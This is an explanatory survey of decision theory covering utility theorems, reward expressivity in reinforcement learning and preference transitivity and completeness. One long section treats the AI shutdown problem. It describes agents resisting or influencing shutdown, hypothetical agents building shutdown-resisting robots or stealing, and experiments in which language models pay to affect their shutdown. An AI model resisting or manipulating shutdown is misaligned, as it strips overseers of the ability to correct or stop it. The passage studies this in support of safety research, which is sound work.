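Step 2 is also a way to measure utility. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015), you would rather go on holiday to Cardiff than to Bangkok, and to Bangkok than to Amsterdam. You find Bangkok as good as a lottery with a 3/4 chance of Cardiff and a 1/4 chance of Amsterdam. If Amsterdam is worth 0 and Cardiff 1, Bangkok is worth 3/4. If Amsterdam is worth 1 and Cardiff 5, Bangkok is worth 4. We can choose the zero and the unit, as with Celsius and Fahrenheit, and your preferences then fix every other value. Because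 the zero is arbitrary, a utility above zero doesn't mean that an outcome is good. We also can't use these utilities to compare how strongly different people value the outcomes, because someone who loves all three cities and someone who hates them all can have the same utility function.

*From Axioms to Algorithms* (2025) gives a machine-checked proof of the theorem in Lean 4, including the uniqueness of u up to the choice of zero and unit. The proof is therefore not in doubt, but people dispute the axioms. Continuity implies that you would accept some small risk of death for the chance to gain $10. Many people say they would not, but they would cross a street to pick up a $10 bill.

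Independence faces a harder problem, which Maurice Allais described in 1953. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* presents it with four lotteries that each draw one of 100 tickets:

| Lottery | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–34 | Tickets 35–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | $0 | $2,500 | $2,400 |
| L2 | $2,400 | $2,400 | $2,400 |
| L3 | $0 | $2,500 | $0 |
| L4 | $2,400 | $2,400 | $0 |

Many people prefer L2 to L1 because L2 guarantees $2,400, but prefer L3 to L4 because they will probably win nothing either way and L3 offers the larger prize. No utility function fits both preferences. Tickets 35–100 give the same prize in L1 and L2, so L2 ≻ L1 requires 0.34u($2,400) to be greater than 0.01u($0) + 0.33u($2,500). L3 ≻ L4 requires the reverse inequality. One response is to treat winning nothing after turning down a certain $2,400 as a different outcome from simply winning nothing.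 This restores consistency, but if we may always redescribe outcomes like this, no preferences can violate expected utility theory.

### When nobody supplies the probabilities

Most decisions, unlike lotteries, don't come with known probabilities. In 1954 Leonard Savage showed how to derive probabilities from preferences. If you would rather stake a prize on heads than on tails, you presumably think heads is more likely. In Savage's framework, the agent has preferences over acts, which assign an outcome to each state of the world. From six axioms, including a counterpart of independence, he derived a unique probability function for the agent's beliefs and a utility function that is unique up to the choice of zero and unit.

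Savage's theorem requires the agent to have preferences over every possible assignment of outcomes to states, even one that assigns "drinking lemonade in hot weather" to a state in which it is cold. The states must also be independent of what the agent does. Someone deciding whether to smoke can't treat the length of her life as a state, because smoking affects it.

In 1965, Richard Jeffrey avoided both problems by applying beliefs and preferences to propositions, including propositions about the agent's actions. If p₁, p₂ and so on are the mutually exclusive ways for p to be true, the value of p is V(p) = V(p₁)P(p₁|p) + V(p₂)P(p₂|p) + …, where P(p₁|p) is the probability of p₁ given p. With finitely many worlds, this is the average value of the worlds in which p is true, weighted by their probabilities.

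Ethan Bolker proved the representation theorem for this theory. It requires a complete, transitive and continuous ranking of a suitably rich set of propositions, and two further axioms called averaging and impartiality. Averaging requires that if p and q can't both be true, "p or q" lies between them in value. Impartiality provides a test of whether two equally good propositions are equally probable, and Jeffrey admitted that it "is there because we need it". Preferences determine much less in this theorem than in Savage's, and the same preferences may fit two probability functions that disagree about which of two propositions is more likely. Economists who want to infer beliefs from preferences have therefore largely ignored the theory, but James Joyce thinks preferences shouldn't be expected to determine beliefs.

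### Expected value and the laws of preference logic

Jeffrey's formula is also a preference lifting, since it turns values and probabilities of worlds into a ranking of propositions. We can use it to test the laws that Halldén and von Wright proposed. The averaging axiom, for example, can't be extended to propositions that may both be true. Suppose Ada thinks that a dog and a cat would fight, and values having only a dog or only a cat at 10 and having both at 0. If these three outcomes are equally likely, having a dog is worth 5 and so is having a cat, but having a dog or a cat is worth 6.67, which is more than either.

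Contraposition, the law that p ≻ q implies ¬q ≻ ¬p, fails too. Suppose an employee is waiting to hear about her job:

| Outcome | Probability | Value |
|---|---|---|
| p: she is promoted | 0.1 | 10 |
| q: she keeps her present job | 0.5 | 5 |
| neither: she is dismissed | 0.4 | −8.75 |

She prefers p to q, because 10 is more than 5. The values of the negations are:

- V(¬p) = (0.5 × 5 − 0.4 × 8.75) / 0.9 = −1/0.9 ≈ −1.11
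- V(¬q) = (0.1 × 10 − 0.4 × 8.75) / 0.5 = −2.5/0.5 = −5

If she learns that she won't be promoted (¬p), she will probably still have a job, but if she learns that she won't keep her present job (¬q), the chance of dismissal rises to 80 percent. So she prefers ¬p to ¬q, the opposite of what contraposition requires.

The example also refutes expansion. Under expansion, we compare ¬q with ¬p by comparing "¬q without ¬p" with "¬p without ¬q". Here these are p and q, so ¬q would have to be better than ¬p.

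Contraposition fails here because the value of a proposition's negation depends on the proposition's probability as well as its value. The overall expected value, V(p)P(p) + V(¬p)P(¬p), is 0 in this example, so V(¬p) = −V(p)P(p)/P(¬p). Rescher's condition that V(¬p) = −V(p), which guarantees contraposition, is the special case in which p and ¬p are equally likely. More generally, contraposition holds between any two equally probable propositions, but here q is five times as likely as p.

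### Tasks that a reward can't express

In reinforcement learning, an agent chooses an action at each step and receives a reward. Researchers usually model its surroundings as a Markov decision process, in which the current state and the agent's action determine the probabilities of the next state. A policy specifies what to do in each state. A Markov reward depends only on the latest step. The agent maximises the expected value of r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …, where later rewards count for less if the discount factor γ is below 1.

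Richard Sutton's "reward hypothesis" is that we can think of all goals as maximising the expected sum of some reward. To test it, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, treated a task as a preference that a designer wants an agent to satisfy. The designer may specify this preference as a set of acceptable policies, a partial ranking of policies, or a partial ranking of trajectories (sequences of states and actions). For each kind of task, they proved that some environments have tasks that no Markov reward can express.

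Their main example has two states and two actions, and the agent should take a different action in each state. For instance, a robot might alternate between two rooms whatever it does, and either play music or stay quiet in each. Its owner wants music in exactly one room and doesn't mind which. With a Markov reward, a policy's value is the sum of one amount for what the robot does in the first room and another for what it does in the second. The two acceptable policies together include music once and silence once in each room. So do the two unacceptable policies, music in both rooms and music in neither. The two pairs therefore have the same total value, so the acceptable policies can't both be better than the unacceptable ones. "Always move in the same direction" is another task with no Markov reward, if the state contains only the agent's position on a grid.

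Abel and colleagues also found an efficient algorithm that either constructs a suitable reward or shows that none exists. A policy's value is a sum of rewards weighted by how often the agent is expected to collect them, so the designer's requirements become linear inequalities that standard software can solve. They applied the algorithm to random sets of acceptable policies, mostly in environments with four states and three actions. In nearly every setting they tried, some of the sets had no Markov reward, so such tasks also arise outside contrived examples. They also proved that a task may have a suitable reward in each of several environments but no single reward that works in all of them.

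Abel and Ho (2026), in *The syntax and semantics of goals*, restate the main result as if every finite environment had a task that no reward can express. This is too strong, because an environment with one state and one action has only one policy, so it has no inexpressible task.

### From preferences over histories to a sum of rewards

A reward function can express the robot's task if the state includes whether the robot played music in the previous room. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin et al., 2022) explains when such changes to the state are necessary. It starts with preferences over histories, which are finite sequences of observations and actions, and over lotteries between histories. If these preferences satisfy the von Neumann-Morgenstern axioms, each history can be given a utility. We could then define the reward for a step as the change in utility it produces, but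 calculating that reward might require remembering the whole history.

To get a Markov reward, Bowling and colleagues add an axiom called temporal γ-indifference. Let t be a single step, and let t·A be t followed by A. For each t there must be a number γ(t) from 0 to 1 such that, for all A and B:

(1/(1 + γ(t)))(t·A) + (γ(t)/(1 + γ(t)))B ∼ (1/(1 + γ(t)))(t·B) + (γ(t)/(1 + γ(t)))A

In terms of utility, this means that u(t·A) − u(t·B) = γ(t)(u(A) − u(B)). Putting the same step t before A and B multiplies the difference between their utilities by γ(t). For example, if A has utility 10, B has utility 4 and γ(t) is 1/2, then the utility of t·A must be 3 more than that of t·B.

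The sum of rewards follows quickly. Give the empty history a utility of 0, and let r(t) be the utility of the step t alone. If B is the empty history, the equation becomes u(t·A) − r(t) = γ(t)u(A), so:

u(t·A) = r(t) + γ(t)u(A)

Applying this repeatedly to a history of three steps gives r(t₁) + γ(t₁)r(t₂) + γ(t₁)γ(t₂)r(t₃). If γ is the same for every step, this is the usual discounted sum. Bowling and colleagues proved that the five axioms hold exactly when such a reward and discount exist, and formalised the theorem in Lean 4.

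The owner who wants music in only one room violates the new axiom, because she prefers silence in the second room if the first had music, and music if it didn't. A reward function with nonnegative γ(t) can't represent this reversal, since adding the same first step to two histories can shrink or remove the difference in their value but not reverse it. Adding the previous action to the state helps because "silence after music" and "silence after silence" then count as different steps.

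Abel and colleagues also give a different kind of example, in which two policies differ only in a state the agent never reaches. No reward can make one policy better than the other. Bowling and colleagues exclude preferences between such policies by assumption, because the policies produce the same histories. This is reasonable if we care only about what happens, but a designer may want a robot to be ready to behave well in an emergency that never occurs.

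### Limits, priorities and memory

Some common engineering goals violate the other axioms. Suppose a delivery company wants to earn as much as possible while using at most 10 units of energy per trip on average. A fast route earns 10 and uses 12 units, a slow route earns 4 and uses 8, and staying put earns nothing and uses 4. The company prefers the slow route because the fast one exceeds the limit. But if either choice carries a one-half chance of staying put instead, the fast route averages 8 units and earns 5, while the slow one earns 2, so the company now prefers the fast route, which violates independence. Bowling and colleagues use a similar example, and another in which a limit violates continuity.

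Absolute priorities are different because they violate only continuity. In 1954 Melvin Hausner proved that without this axiom we can still calculate expected utilities, but each utility may have to be a list of numbers, compared lexicographically. Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman (2025), in *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, extend this result to agents that act over time. They consider an outcome so bad that any chance of it is worse than any safe lottery. If everything else satisfies continuity, two numbers are enough, one for safety and one for ordinary reward. The agent minimises the chance of the unsafe outcome and uses reward only to break ties.

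A single number can't replace the pair, even with only three outcomes: a disaster and two safe ones of different value. The chance of disaster in a lottery over these outcomes can take uncountably many values, which play the same role as the safety scores in Debreu's example. Shakerinava and colleagues show that the best policies for such an agent keep many convenient properties of ordinary reward maximisation that the best policies under a limit on average cost lack.

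But the priority may be stricter than designers want. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, in discussing absolute moral prohibitions, that many acts carry some small chance of killing an innocent person. Unless two acts carry exactly the same risk, such an agent ignores every other difference between them. The taxi agent that first minimises expected norm violations and then maximises reward has the same weakness.

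Other goals require the agent to remember earlier rewards. Suppose an agent first receives a reward of 0 or 1 at random and can then choose a second reward of 0 or 1, and its designer strongly dislikes variation in the total. The agent should choose the opposite of what it received, so that the total is always 1, but it can do this only if the state includes the first reward. Abel and Ho mention 2025 work by Ávila Pires and others, who also let the agent track a running total and so can express goals such as keeping a total within a certain range.

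*History-Dependent Recursive Preferences in Markov Decision Processes* (2026) covers the more general case where preferences may depend on the entire past. If these preferences are complete, transitive and continuous, and the decision maker always agrees with her future self once the next state is known, we can still calculate utility one step at a time. However, the rules for combining present and future value and for dealing with risk may depend on the history.

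Memory doesn't help with every task. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) also discusses "modal" tasks, which concern what an agent could do as well as what it does, such as never entering a place it couldn't leave again. Whether it could leave depends on the environment, so a designer who doesn't know the environment can't write a single reward that expresses this task everywhere.

### Coherent preferences and actual ones

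All these theorems show how to describe preferences that satisfy the axioms, but they are not evidence that anyone has such preferences, and people with Allais's preferences do not. In response to findings about human irrationality, Bowling and colleagues say that people may have rational goals even if they pursue them badly. This is possible, but their theorem assumes it.

*Decision Theory, Philosophical Perspectives* treats representation theorems as the most compelling arguments that rational people maximise expected utility, because the theorems derive this principle from weaker and more plausible ones. The argument depends on its axioms, and philosophers dispute whether rationality requires even completeness or transitivity.

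Someone can satisfy the axioms without having utilities in her head. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Decision Theory*, Katie Steele and Orri Stefánsson cite critics who say that the probabilities and utilities in Savage's theorem may differ from the agent's real beliefs and desires, and that a different formula might describe her thinking better. Steele and Stefánsson still think that real beliefs and desires best explain why the expected utility formula fits. This claim needs evidence about the agent, not just the theorem. Abel and Ho argue that a reward of 7 has no meaning by itself, and that two reward functions mean the same thing if they produce the same preferences.

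Showing that an agent's behaviour fits some utility function is informative only if we restrict the function beforehand, for example by requiring a Markov reward on a fixed set of states. If entire histories count as outcomes, every deterministic policy maximises some utility function. One such function assigns 1 to each history in which the agent follows the policy and 0 to all others.

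## Must preferences be complete and transitive?

A single utility function can represent only preferences that are complete and transitive. Philosophers have proposed counterexamples to both conditions, and defenders reply that a trader could take money from anyone who violates them. Completeness also matters for AI design, because some AI safety researchers want to build agents with incomplete preferences so that the agents won't resist being shut down.

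### Coffee, pain and ornaments

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an example with 1,000 cups of coffee, numbered C0 to C999 by how many grains of sugar each contains. A drinker who dislikes sugar can't taste a difference of one grain, so C0 ∼ C1, C1 ∼ C2, and so on up to C998 ∼ C999. If indifference were transitive, C0 would be as good as C999. But she can taste 999 grains, so C0 ≻ C999. The example counts against the transitivity of indifference, and so of weak preference, but not of strict preference.

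Warren Quinn's "self-torturer" (1990) is a problem for the transitivity of strict preference. A man wears a device with settings from 0 to 1,000, each slightly more painful than the last. Every week he may move up one setting and receive $10,000, but he may never move down. Each step looks worth taking, so he prefers 1 to 0, 2 to 1, and so on. But at the highest settings, he would gladly give up his whole fortune to return to 0.

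George Schumm's example (1987) also produces a cycle of strict preferences. An agent compares three boxes of Christmas ornaments, each with a red, a green and a blue ball. The agent prefers box 1 to box 2 because box 1 has the more attractive red ball and the other colours seem equal. Similarly, the agent prefers box 2 to box 3 only because of its green ball, and box 3 to box 1 only because of its blue ball.

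This cycle depends on the same thing as the coffee example. The red balls in boxes 1 and 2 each seem as good as the one in box 3, but not as good as each other. Suppose that the balls have these values, and that the agent notices only differences greater than 1:

| | Red | Green | Blue | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Box 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| Box 2 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Box 3 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 3 |

In each comparison she notices one large advantage and misses two small disadvantages that together cancel it out. With better eyesight she would find the boxes equally good. This supports the common reply that such cycles come from human limitations and not from rational preferences. The reply is harder to apply to the self-torturer, since it is unclear how much a barely noticeable increase in pain should count.

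### Arguments for transitivity

The best-known argument for transitivity is the money pump, which goes back to Frank Ramsey in the 1920s. A stamp collector prefers stamp A to B, B to C, and C to A, and will pay 10 cents for any swap she prefers. She enters a shop with A.

1. The dealer offers C for A and 10 cents. She accepts.
2. The dealer offers B for C and 10 cents. She accepts, and has now paid 20 cents.
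3. The dealer offers A for B and 10 cents. She accepts, and owns A again but is 30 cents poorer.

The dealer can repeat this as long as the collector keeps accepting. The argument has two unstated assumptions. One is that she has preferences over combinations of stamps and money, not just over stamps. The other is that each swap is worth some money to her, however much she has already paid. The second assumption fails if she stops paying once she has lost a dollar, and her loss is then limited to that dollar.

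The coffee drinker is harder to exploit because she has no reason to accept free swaps between cups she finds equally good. If she did accept them, a dealer could move her from C0 to C999 one grain at a time and then charge her to go back.

Donald Davidson argued in 1976 that transitivity is part of what "preferred to" means. If length were not transitive, he asked, what would it mean to measure it with a number? Dorr, Nebel and Zuehl (2023), in *The case for comparability*, cite a similar observation about an invented word. If John is "glofer" than Mary and Mary is glofer than Fred, we know that John is glofer than Fred without knowing what "glof" means. But they don't think that people who reject the transitivity of "better than" misunderstand the word "better". Stuart Rachels and Larry Temkin have argued against it, and seem to understand their own claims very well. Dorr and colleagues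 disagree with them, but regard the dispute as substantive.

A third argument is that preferences should guide choice. If A ≻ B ≻ C ≻ A, each option is worse than another, so the agent has no basis for choosing. But some preferences, such as those about lottery results, never guide a choice. Choice also requires much less than transitivity, because any finite set of options without a cycle contains at least one that no other option beats. Indifference doesn't guide choice either, and nobody thinks it irrational for that reason. The argument therefore works best against cycles and has little force against the coffee drinker.

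### Thresholds and intervals

Davidson allowed that someone might invent a way to measure a relation that isn't transitive. For indifference, one way is to add a threshold δ, the largest difference that the agent fails to notice:

A ≻ B exactly when u(A) − u(B) > δ

For the coffee drinker, let the utility of a cup be minus its number of grains, and let δ be 50. Then C0 ∼ C50 and C50 ∼ C100, but C0 ≻ C100. Strict preference stays transitive, since two differences that each exceed δ add up to more than δ.

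If we count every pair without a strict preference as a tie, preferences over a finite set have a representation of this kind exactly when two conditions hold for all A, B, C and D:

- If A ≻ B and B ≻ C, then A ≻ D or D ≻ C.
- If A ≻ B and C ≻ D, then A ≻ D or C ≻ B.

A more flexible method gives each option an interval instead of a number, and ranks A above B when A's whole interval lies above B's. This requires only the second condition. Suppose the drinker prefers C0 to C60 and C60 to C120, but has no preference between any of these and a cup with an unknown amount of sugar. No fixed threshold fits these preferences, because C0 and C120 differ by more than 2δ and the unknown cup can't be within δ of both. Intervals can represent them by giving the unknown cup a long interval that overlaps the other three.

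The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy states the result about intervals without restricting it to finite sets, but some restriction is necessary. The car buyer who puts safety before speed satisfies the condition but has no interval representation. If she had one, the lower ends of the intervals would give her a utility function, and Debreu proved that she has none.

The threshold can also vary with both of the options being compared. On a finite set, this most general version can represent strict preferences exactly when they contain no cycles. None of these methods can represent the self-torturer's preferences, because each requires some number to rise with every strict preference, and a number can't keep rising around a cycle.

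The shortest cycle is A ≻ B ≻ A. For example, someone may want a painting on her office wall and also want the wall bare. If p means that the painting is on the wall, she holds both p ≻ ¬p and ¬p ≻ p. In classical logic, if strict preference is asymmetric, these two preferences imply every other preference. From p ≻ ¬p it follows that p ≻ ¬p or q ≻ ¬q, whatever q is. But ¬p ≻ p rules out p ≻ ¬p, which leaves q ≻ ¬q. A logic that tolerates contradictions can block this by rejecting the inference from "X or Y" and "not X" to Y. A less drastic solution is to record that she prefers the painting in one respect and the bare wall in another.

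### Kinds of gap

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes three kinds of incompleteness. Some gaps can be resolved in exactly one way, for instance when a person has a ranking but hasn't thought enough to know what it is. Others can be resolved in several ways, and nothing about the person settles which. A third kind can't be resolved at all. For example, someone may be unable to rank the destruction of the pyramids at Giza against the extinction of the giant panda, however long she thinks. A program that elicits preferences by asking questions can discover the answer only in the first case. In the other two, a user who is forced to answer may not give the same answer again.

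The usual evidence for a gap is that slightly improving one option does not make the person prefer it, as with Ada's sturdier umbrella. In *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, Thornley (2025) gives the example of someone who prefers mint ice cream with chocolate chips to plain mint, but has no preference between pistachio and either of them.

This pattern proves there is a gap only if indifference is transitive. Suppose that plain mint is worth 0 to you, pistachio 30 and mint with chips 60, and that you notice only differences greater than 50. You would then prefer mint with chips to plain mint and have no preference between pistachio and either of them, even without a gap. The pattern is stronger evidence of a gap when the improvement is far too large to overlook.

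As with Ben's evenings, a set of utility functions can represent such gaps. Suppose you judge ice cream by two standards:

| | Pistachio | Mint | Mint with chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Richness | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Freshness | 1 | 2 | 3 |

Both standards favour mint with chips over plain mint, so you prefer mint with chips. But they disagree about how pistachio compares with either kind of mint, which leaves a gap between pistachio and both of them. We can compare lotteries in the same way, using their expected utility under each function.

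### The case against gaps

Dorr and colleagues deny that "better than" leaves some options incomparable. They argue that every comparative in ordinary language obeys a principle they call Comparability: if each of x and y is at least as F as itself, then x is at least as F as y or y is at least as F as x. The opening condition excludes things like the number five, which isn't as blue as anything, even itself.

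Dorr and colleagues argue that we need Comparability to explain why some inferences seem obviously valid, such as "the soup is good and the salad isn't, so the soup is better than the salad". They accept that if the soup is good and the salad is at least as good as the soup, then the salad is good too. Since the salad isn't good, it is not at least as good as the soup. But it only follows that the soup is better if we can rule out a gap, where neither is at least as good as the other. Anyone who believes in gaps has to reject the inference or explain it in some other way.

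Some apparent gaps also involve two meanings of a word. It is odd to ask whether a seminar is at least as long as Fifth Avenue, because one length is in hours and the other in miles. Dorr and colleagues suggest that "good" may change meaning in a similar way when we compare a cup of coffee with a film.

This is a serious challenge to gaps in betterness, but it doesn't show that a formal relation with gaps is incoherent. Dorr and colleagues set aside technical uses such as the logician's "at least as strong as", which means "entails" and leaves many pairs unranked. Thornley also uses "preference" as a technical term. In this sense, an agent prefers X to Y if it would always choose X over Y, and lacks a preference if it would choose between them at random. An agent can plainly choose at random between pistachio and either kind of mint, yet always choose mint with chips over plain mint.

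### Trading with gaps

Agents with preferential gaps can also face a money pump. Suppose an agent has A, and has a gap between A and B and another between B and A−, a slightly worse version of A. It may swap A for B, and then B for A−. It ends up with something worse than it started with, although it dispreferred neither swap.

It can avoid this by refusing any option that is worse than one it has already turned down. After giving up A, it would refuse A−. John Wentworth and David Lorell had claimed that agents with gaps in their preferences must follow strictly dominated strategies. Sami Petersen's *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (2023) presents theorems to show that they need not.

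Johan Gustafsson and others object that it is irrational for a preference between two options to depend on the past. Thornley replies that this hardly matters to an engineer, who needs only an agent that can make a plan and stick to it. The reply is reasonable, but the rule has another drawback. After giving up A, the agent acts as if it preferred B to A−. Over a long series of choices, it may fill so many gaps in its preferences that it behaves like an agent with complete preferences.

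Wentworth and Lorell argue in *Why Not Subagents* that agents with gaps in their preferences will tend to fill them deliberately. They treat such an agent as a group of subagents that can make contracts with each other. Suppose two subagents must both approve any trade, and one of two equally likely offers will arrive. The first is worth 3 to one subagent and −1 to the other, and the second is the reverse. Without a contract, they reject both offers. If they agree in advance to accept whichever arrives, each can expect to gain 1. The agent then acts on preferences where it used to have gaps. *What's Hard About the Shutdown Problem* treats this as a second level of difficulty, because the behaviour we want from an agent implies gaps, and gaps tend to get filled.

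### Using gaps to allow shutdown

An agent can usually achieve more of its goal if it keeps running, so it has a reason to avoid shutdown. The shutdown problem is to design an agent that shuts down when asked, doesn't interfere with the request, and otherwise does its work well. Complete preferences make this difficult. If the agent is indifferent between a shorter run and a longer one, any improvement to the longer run gives it a reason to resist shutdown, and any improvement to the shorter run gives it a reason to seek shutdown.

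Thornley therefore proposes agents with preference gaps that remain however much either option is improved. The length of a trajectory (a sequence of states and actions) is the number of steps before shutdown. Under the condition Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories (POST), the agent has preferences between many pairs of trajectories of the same length, but none between trajectories of different lengths.

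Thornley argues that such an agent wouldn't decide at random whether to resist. The argument starts from the claim that a competent agent never treats any length as impossible, so in practice it chooses between lotteries over the same set of lengths. Thornley also assumes that an agent with no preference between several outcomes won't give anything up to change their probabilities. For example, if you have no preference among the flavours on a prize wheel, you won't bribe the ice cream seller to bias it. Together with some weaker conditions, this implies a principle called Neutrality, which says that if X is at least as good as Y given each possible length, and better given at least one, the agent chooses X, however the choice affects the probabilities of the lengths.

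Suppose an agent wants only to make paperclips, and resisting shutdown costs it one paperclip:

| | Total if it runs for one step | Total if it runs for two steps | Expected total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allow shutdown | 1 (probability 0.9) | 3 (probability 0.1) | 1.2 |
| Resist shutdown | 0 (probability 0.1) | 2 (probability 0.9) | 1.8 |

An agent that maximises expected paperclips resists shutdown, whereas a neutral agent allows it, because 1 is more than 0 and 3 is more than 2. The proposal's main attraction is that it works even though the agent's goal is bad.

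The argument depends heavily on the assumption about paying, which is less obvious for gaps than for indifference. We can represent a POST agent by a set of utility functions, each of which adds to the number of paperclips an arbitrary bonus for the trajectory's length. If the set includes every possible combination of bonuses, the functions all rank trajectories of the same length in the same way but differ in how they rank trajectories of different lengths, as POST requires. But they also differ in how they rank the two rows of the table, because a large bonus for the longer run favours resisting. An agent that preferred one option to another only when all its functions ranked it higher would therefore have a gap here too, and would sometimes resist. Thornley expects ordinary training to teach agents not to pay for such shifts because doing so wastes the user's money, but his example, bribing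 a barista to hand over one of two identical coffees, involves indifference and not a gap.

### Exceptions and costs

Neutrality prevents an agent from resisting shutdown only when resisting requires the agent to give something up. Thornley thinks it nearly always does, but discusses exceptions. An agent might build its paperclip factory on top of the shutdown button because that is the most convenient site. It might also build a robot that resists shutdown on its behalf only when the agent has a lot to gain from continuing. In one of Thornley's examples, the robot raises the agent's expected earnings given a long run from $2.50 to $3.33 and doesn't change its expected earnings given a short run, so a neutral agent builds it. Thornley considers such cases unlikely to cause serious problems in practice.

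Neutral agents can also be reckless. Suppose an agent can earn its user $1 legally or steal $2, and will earn another $100 if it is still running at the next step. Shutdown is 99 percent likely if it steals and 1 percent likely if it works legally. The expected total is $100 for working and $3 for stealing, but the neutral agent steals, because stealing earns $1 more whether or not it is shut down. Thornley replies that the agent will let us shut it down and retrain it to value honesty, but this helps only if we can undo the damage it has already done.

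In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad (2026) considers this kind of loss too large. In one example, a game lasts two steps, but an agent can press a button to get three more and collect more coins. A POST agent presses it half the time, however many coins the longer game offers, so the loss has no upper limit. Some losses of this kind are avoidable, because Thornley counts only a specific signal as shutdown. A rubbish-collecting robot can still wait for a gap in the traffic, since being hit by a car wouldn't count as shutdown and so wouldn't change the length of its trajectory.

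Thorstad also doubts that we need a solution with such serious drawbacks. Thornley's earlier theorem assumes that the agent doesn't care whether it has interfered with the button. But an urgent request to shut down is evidence that continuing would be harmful, and an agent that cares about human wishes would object to defying it. Thorstad notes that someone could reply by assuming that the agent cares little about human wishes, but would then have to defend that assumption. POST is meant as a safeguard for exactly such agents, so its value depends on how likely they are.

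*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) instead models shutdown as a game in which a robot tries to satisfy a human's preferences. The human communicates a ranking of acts and a wish about shutdown, which must be independent of each other. The human's requests therefore separate work from shutdown, whereas POST builds this separation into the agent's own preferences.

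### Experiments

Thornley et al., in *Towards Shutdownable Agents via Stochastic Choice* (2025), first trained simple agents to satisfy POST in small grid worlds. Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, extended the method to neural networks and language models. An agent plays the same game many times without remembering earlier rounds. In round i, it receives this reward for a coin of value c:

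λ^(a − (i − 1)/k) × c/m

Here λ is a number between 0 and 1, a is how often the agent has already chosen the current length, k is the number of lengths available, and m is the most the agent could collect at that length. Suppose λ is 0.9, there are two lengths, and the agent chose the long one in each of the first four rounds. In the fifth round, the formula multiplies the agent's reward by 0.81 if it chooses the long one again and by about 1.23 if it chooses the short one. Since the agent can't remember which lengths it has chosen, its best policy is to choose a length at random and then collect as much as it can.

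In new grid worlds, the trained agents collected about 74 percent of the coins available for their chosen length, while agents with an ordinary reward collected 64 to 67 percent. Cullen and colleagues suggest that random choice helped prevent overfitting. The trained agents scored about 0.75 and the ordinary agents 0 on a scale where 0 means always choosing the same length and 1 means choosing between two lengths with equal probability.

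A later version of *Towards Shutdownable Agents* reports results for two small language models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. After training on 2,048 multiple-choice questions, both models chose short and long runs almost equally often on new tasks, and almost always picked the better result for each length. The researchers then tested whether the models would accept a worse result to influence shutdown. In one question, a model drafting a speech could make an early shutdown less likely, but its score would fall by one point no matter when shutdown came.

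| | Qwen before | Qwen after | Llama before | Llama after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average probability of paying to influence shutdown | 0.62 | 0.30 | 0.42 | 0.23 |
| Share of questions where paying was the likelier answer | 59% | 1% | 53% | 0% |

The models had trained only on choices between outcomes that were certain, so this is some evidence that POST training leads to Neutrality. Llama's probability moved away from 0.5, so the effect isn't just added randomness, which would have moved it towards 0.5. But Neutrality requires a probability of zero, and a model that chose according to these probabilities would still pay in roughly a quarter to a third of cases.

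The two models also differed on control questions in which influencing shutdown improved the score for every length. Qwen favoured influencing it, as Neutrality requires, but Llama remained reluctant. Llama may therefore have learned partly to avoid influencing shutdown at all, which is safe but doesn't follow from the theory. In an earlier experiment with a smaller Llama model, training reduced the rate of influencing a human overseer from 91 to 47 percent, about what random choice would produce. All these language models answered questions about imaginary shutdowns, but the researchers plan to test agents that carry out tasks on computers and websites.

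## How can a machine store and use "other things being equal" preferences?

Thornley's POST agents have preferences only between trajectories of the same length. Von Wright's holistic preferences, which hold when everything else is equal, have a similar restriction. Philosophers call such preferences ceteris paribus, Latin for "other things being equal". A machine that stores such a preference must also store which other things to hold equal, and it must combine many of these preferences into a ranking of complete outcomes.

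### Equal or normal?

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a man who prefers red wine to white, ceteris paribus, but not if only the red wine is poisonous. Two readings of "ceteris paribus" make his preferences consistent. If it means "all else being equal", his preference applies only to meals that are alike except for the colour of the wine, so either both wines are poisonous or neither is. If it means "all else being normal", his preference applies only to normal meals, where nobody has poisoned the wine.

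The "all else being equal" and "all else being normal" readings can give different results. If both wines are poisonous, someone who prefers red to white all else being equal must still prefer the red, but someone who prefers it all else being normal need not. *Modal Logic for Ceteris Paribus Preferences* (van Benthem, Girard and Roy, 2009) gives the example of someone who prefers red wine unless she is having fish. If fish is an unusual dinner for her, she prefers red all else being normal, but not all else being equal, because she prefers white when both meals include fish.

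A program that uses the normal reading also needs to know what is normal, for instance from a second ranking like Parent's, while one that uses the equal reading needs to know what to hold equal. In *Representing Preferences as Ceteris Paribus Comparatives* (1994), Doyle and Wellman suggest that the normal reading is better for defaults and the equal reading is better for preferences that hold in every context. Their paper and CP-nets both use the equal reading.

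### Comparing only what is otherwise alike

Doyle and Wellman wanted planning programs to accept preferences one at a time, and showed that the every-against-every rule prevents this. Suppose someone tells a program that well-paid jobs are at least as good as badly paid ones, and that short hours are at least as good as long hours. Under that rule, a well-paid job with long hours is at least as good as a badly paid job with short hours because of the pay, and the reverse is also true because of the hours. The two jobs must therefore be equally good, and the person can't then add that they would rather have the money. However many preferences of this kind they list, outcomes fall into at most three levels: those with every advantage, those with none, and all the others, which tie.

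They solve this by dividing outcomes into classes whose members are alike in all other respects, and comparing outcomes only within a class. For a question about pay, jobs with long hours form one class and jobs with short hours another. For a question about hours, jobs are grouped by pay. Then p is at least as good as q if, within each class, every outcome with p but not q is at least as good as every outcome with q but not p. This definition includes Halldén's expansion law, so contraposition holds too. The well-paid job with long hours and the badly paid job with short hours are never in the same class, so she can still rank them as she likes.

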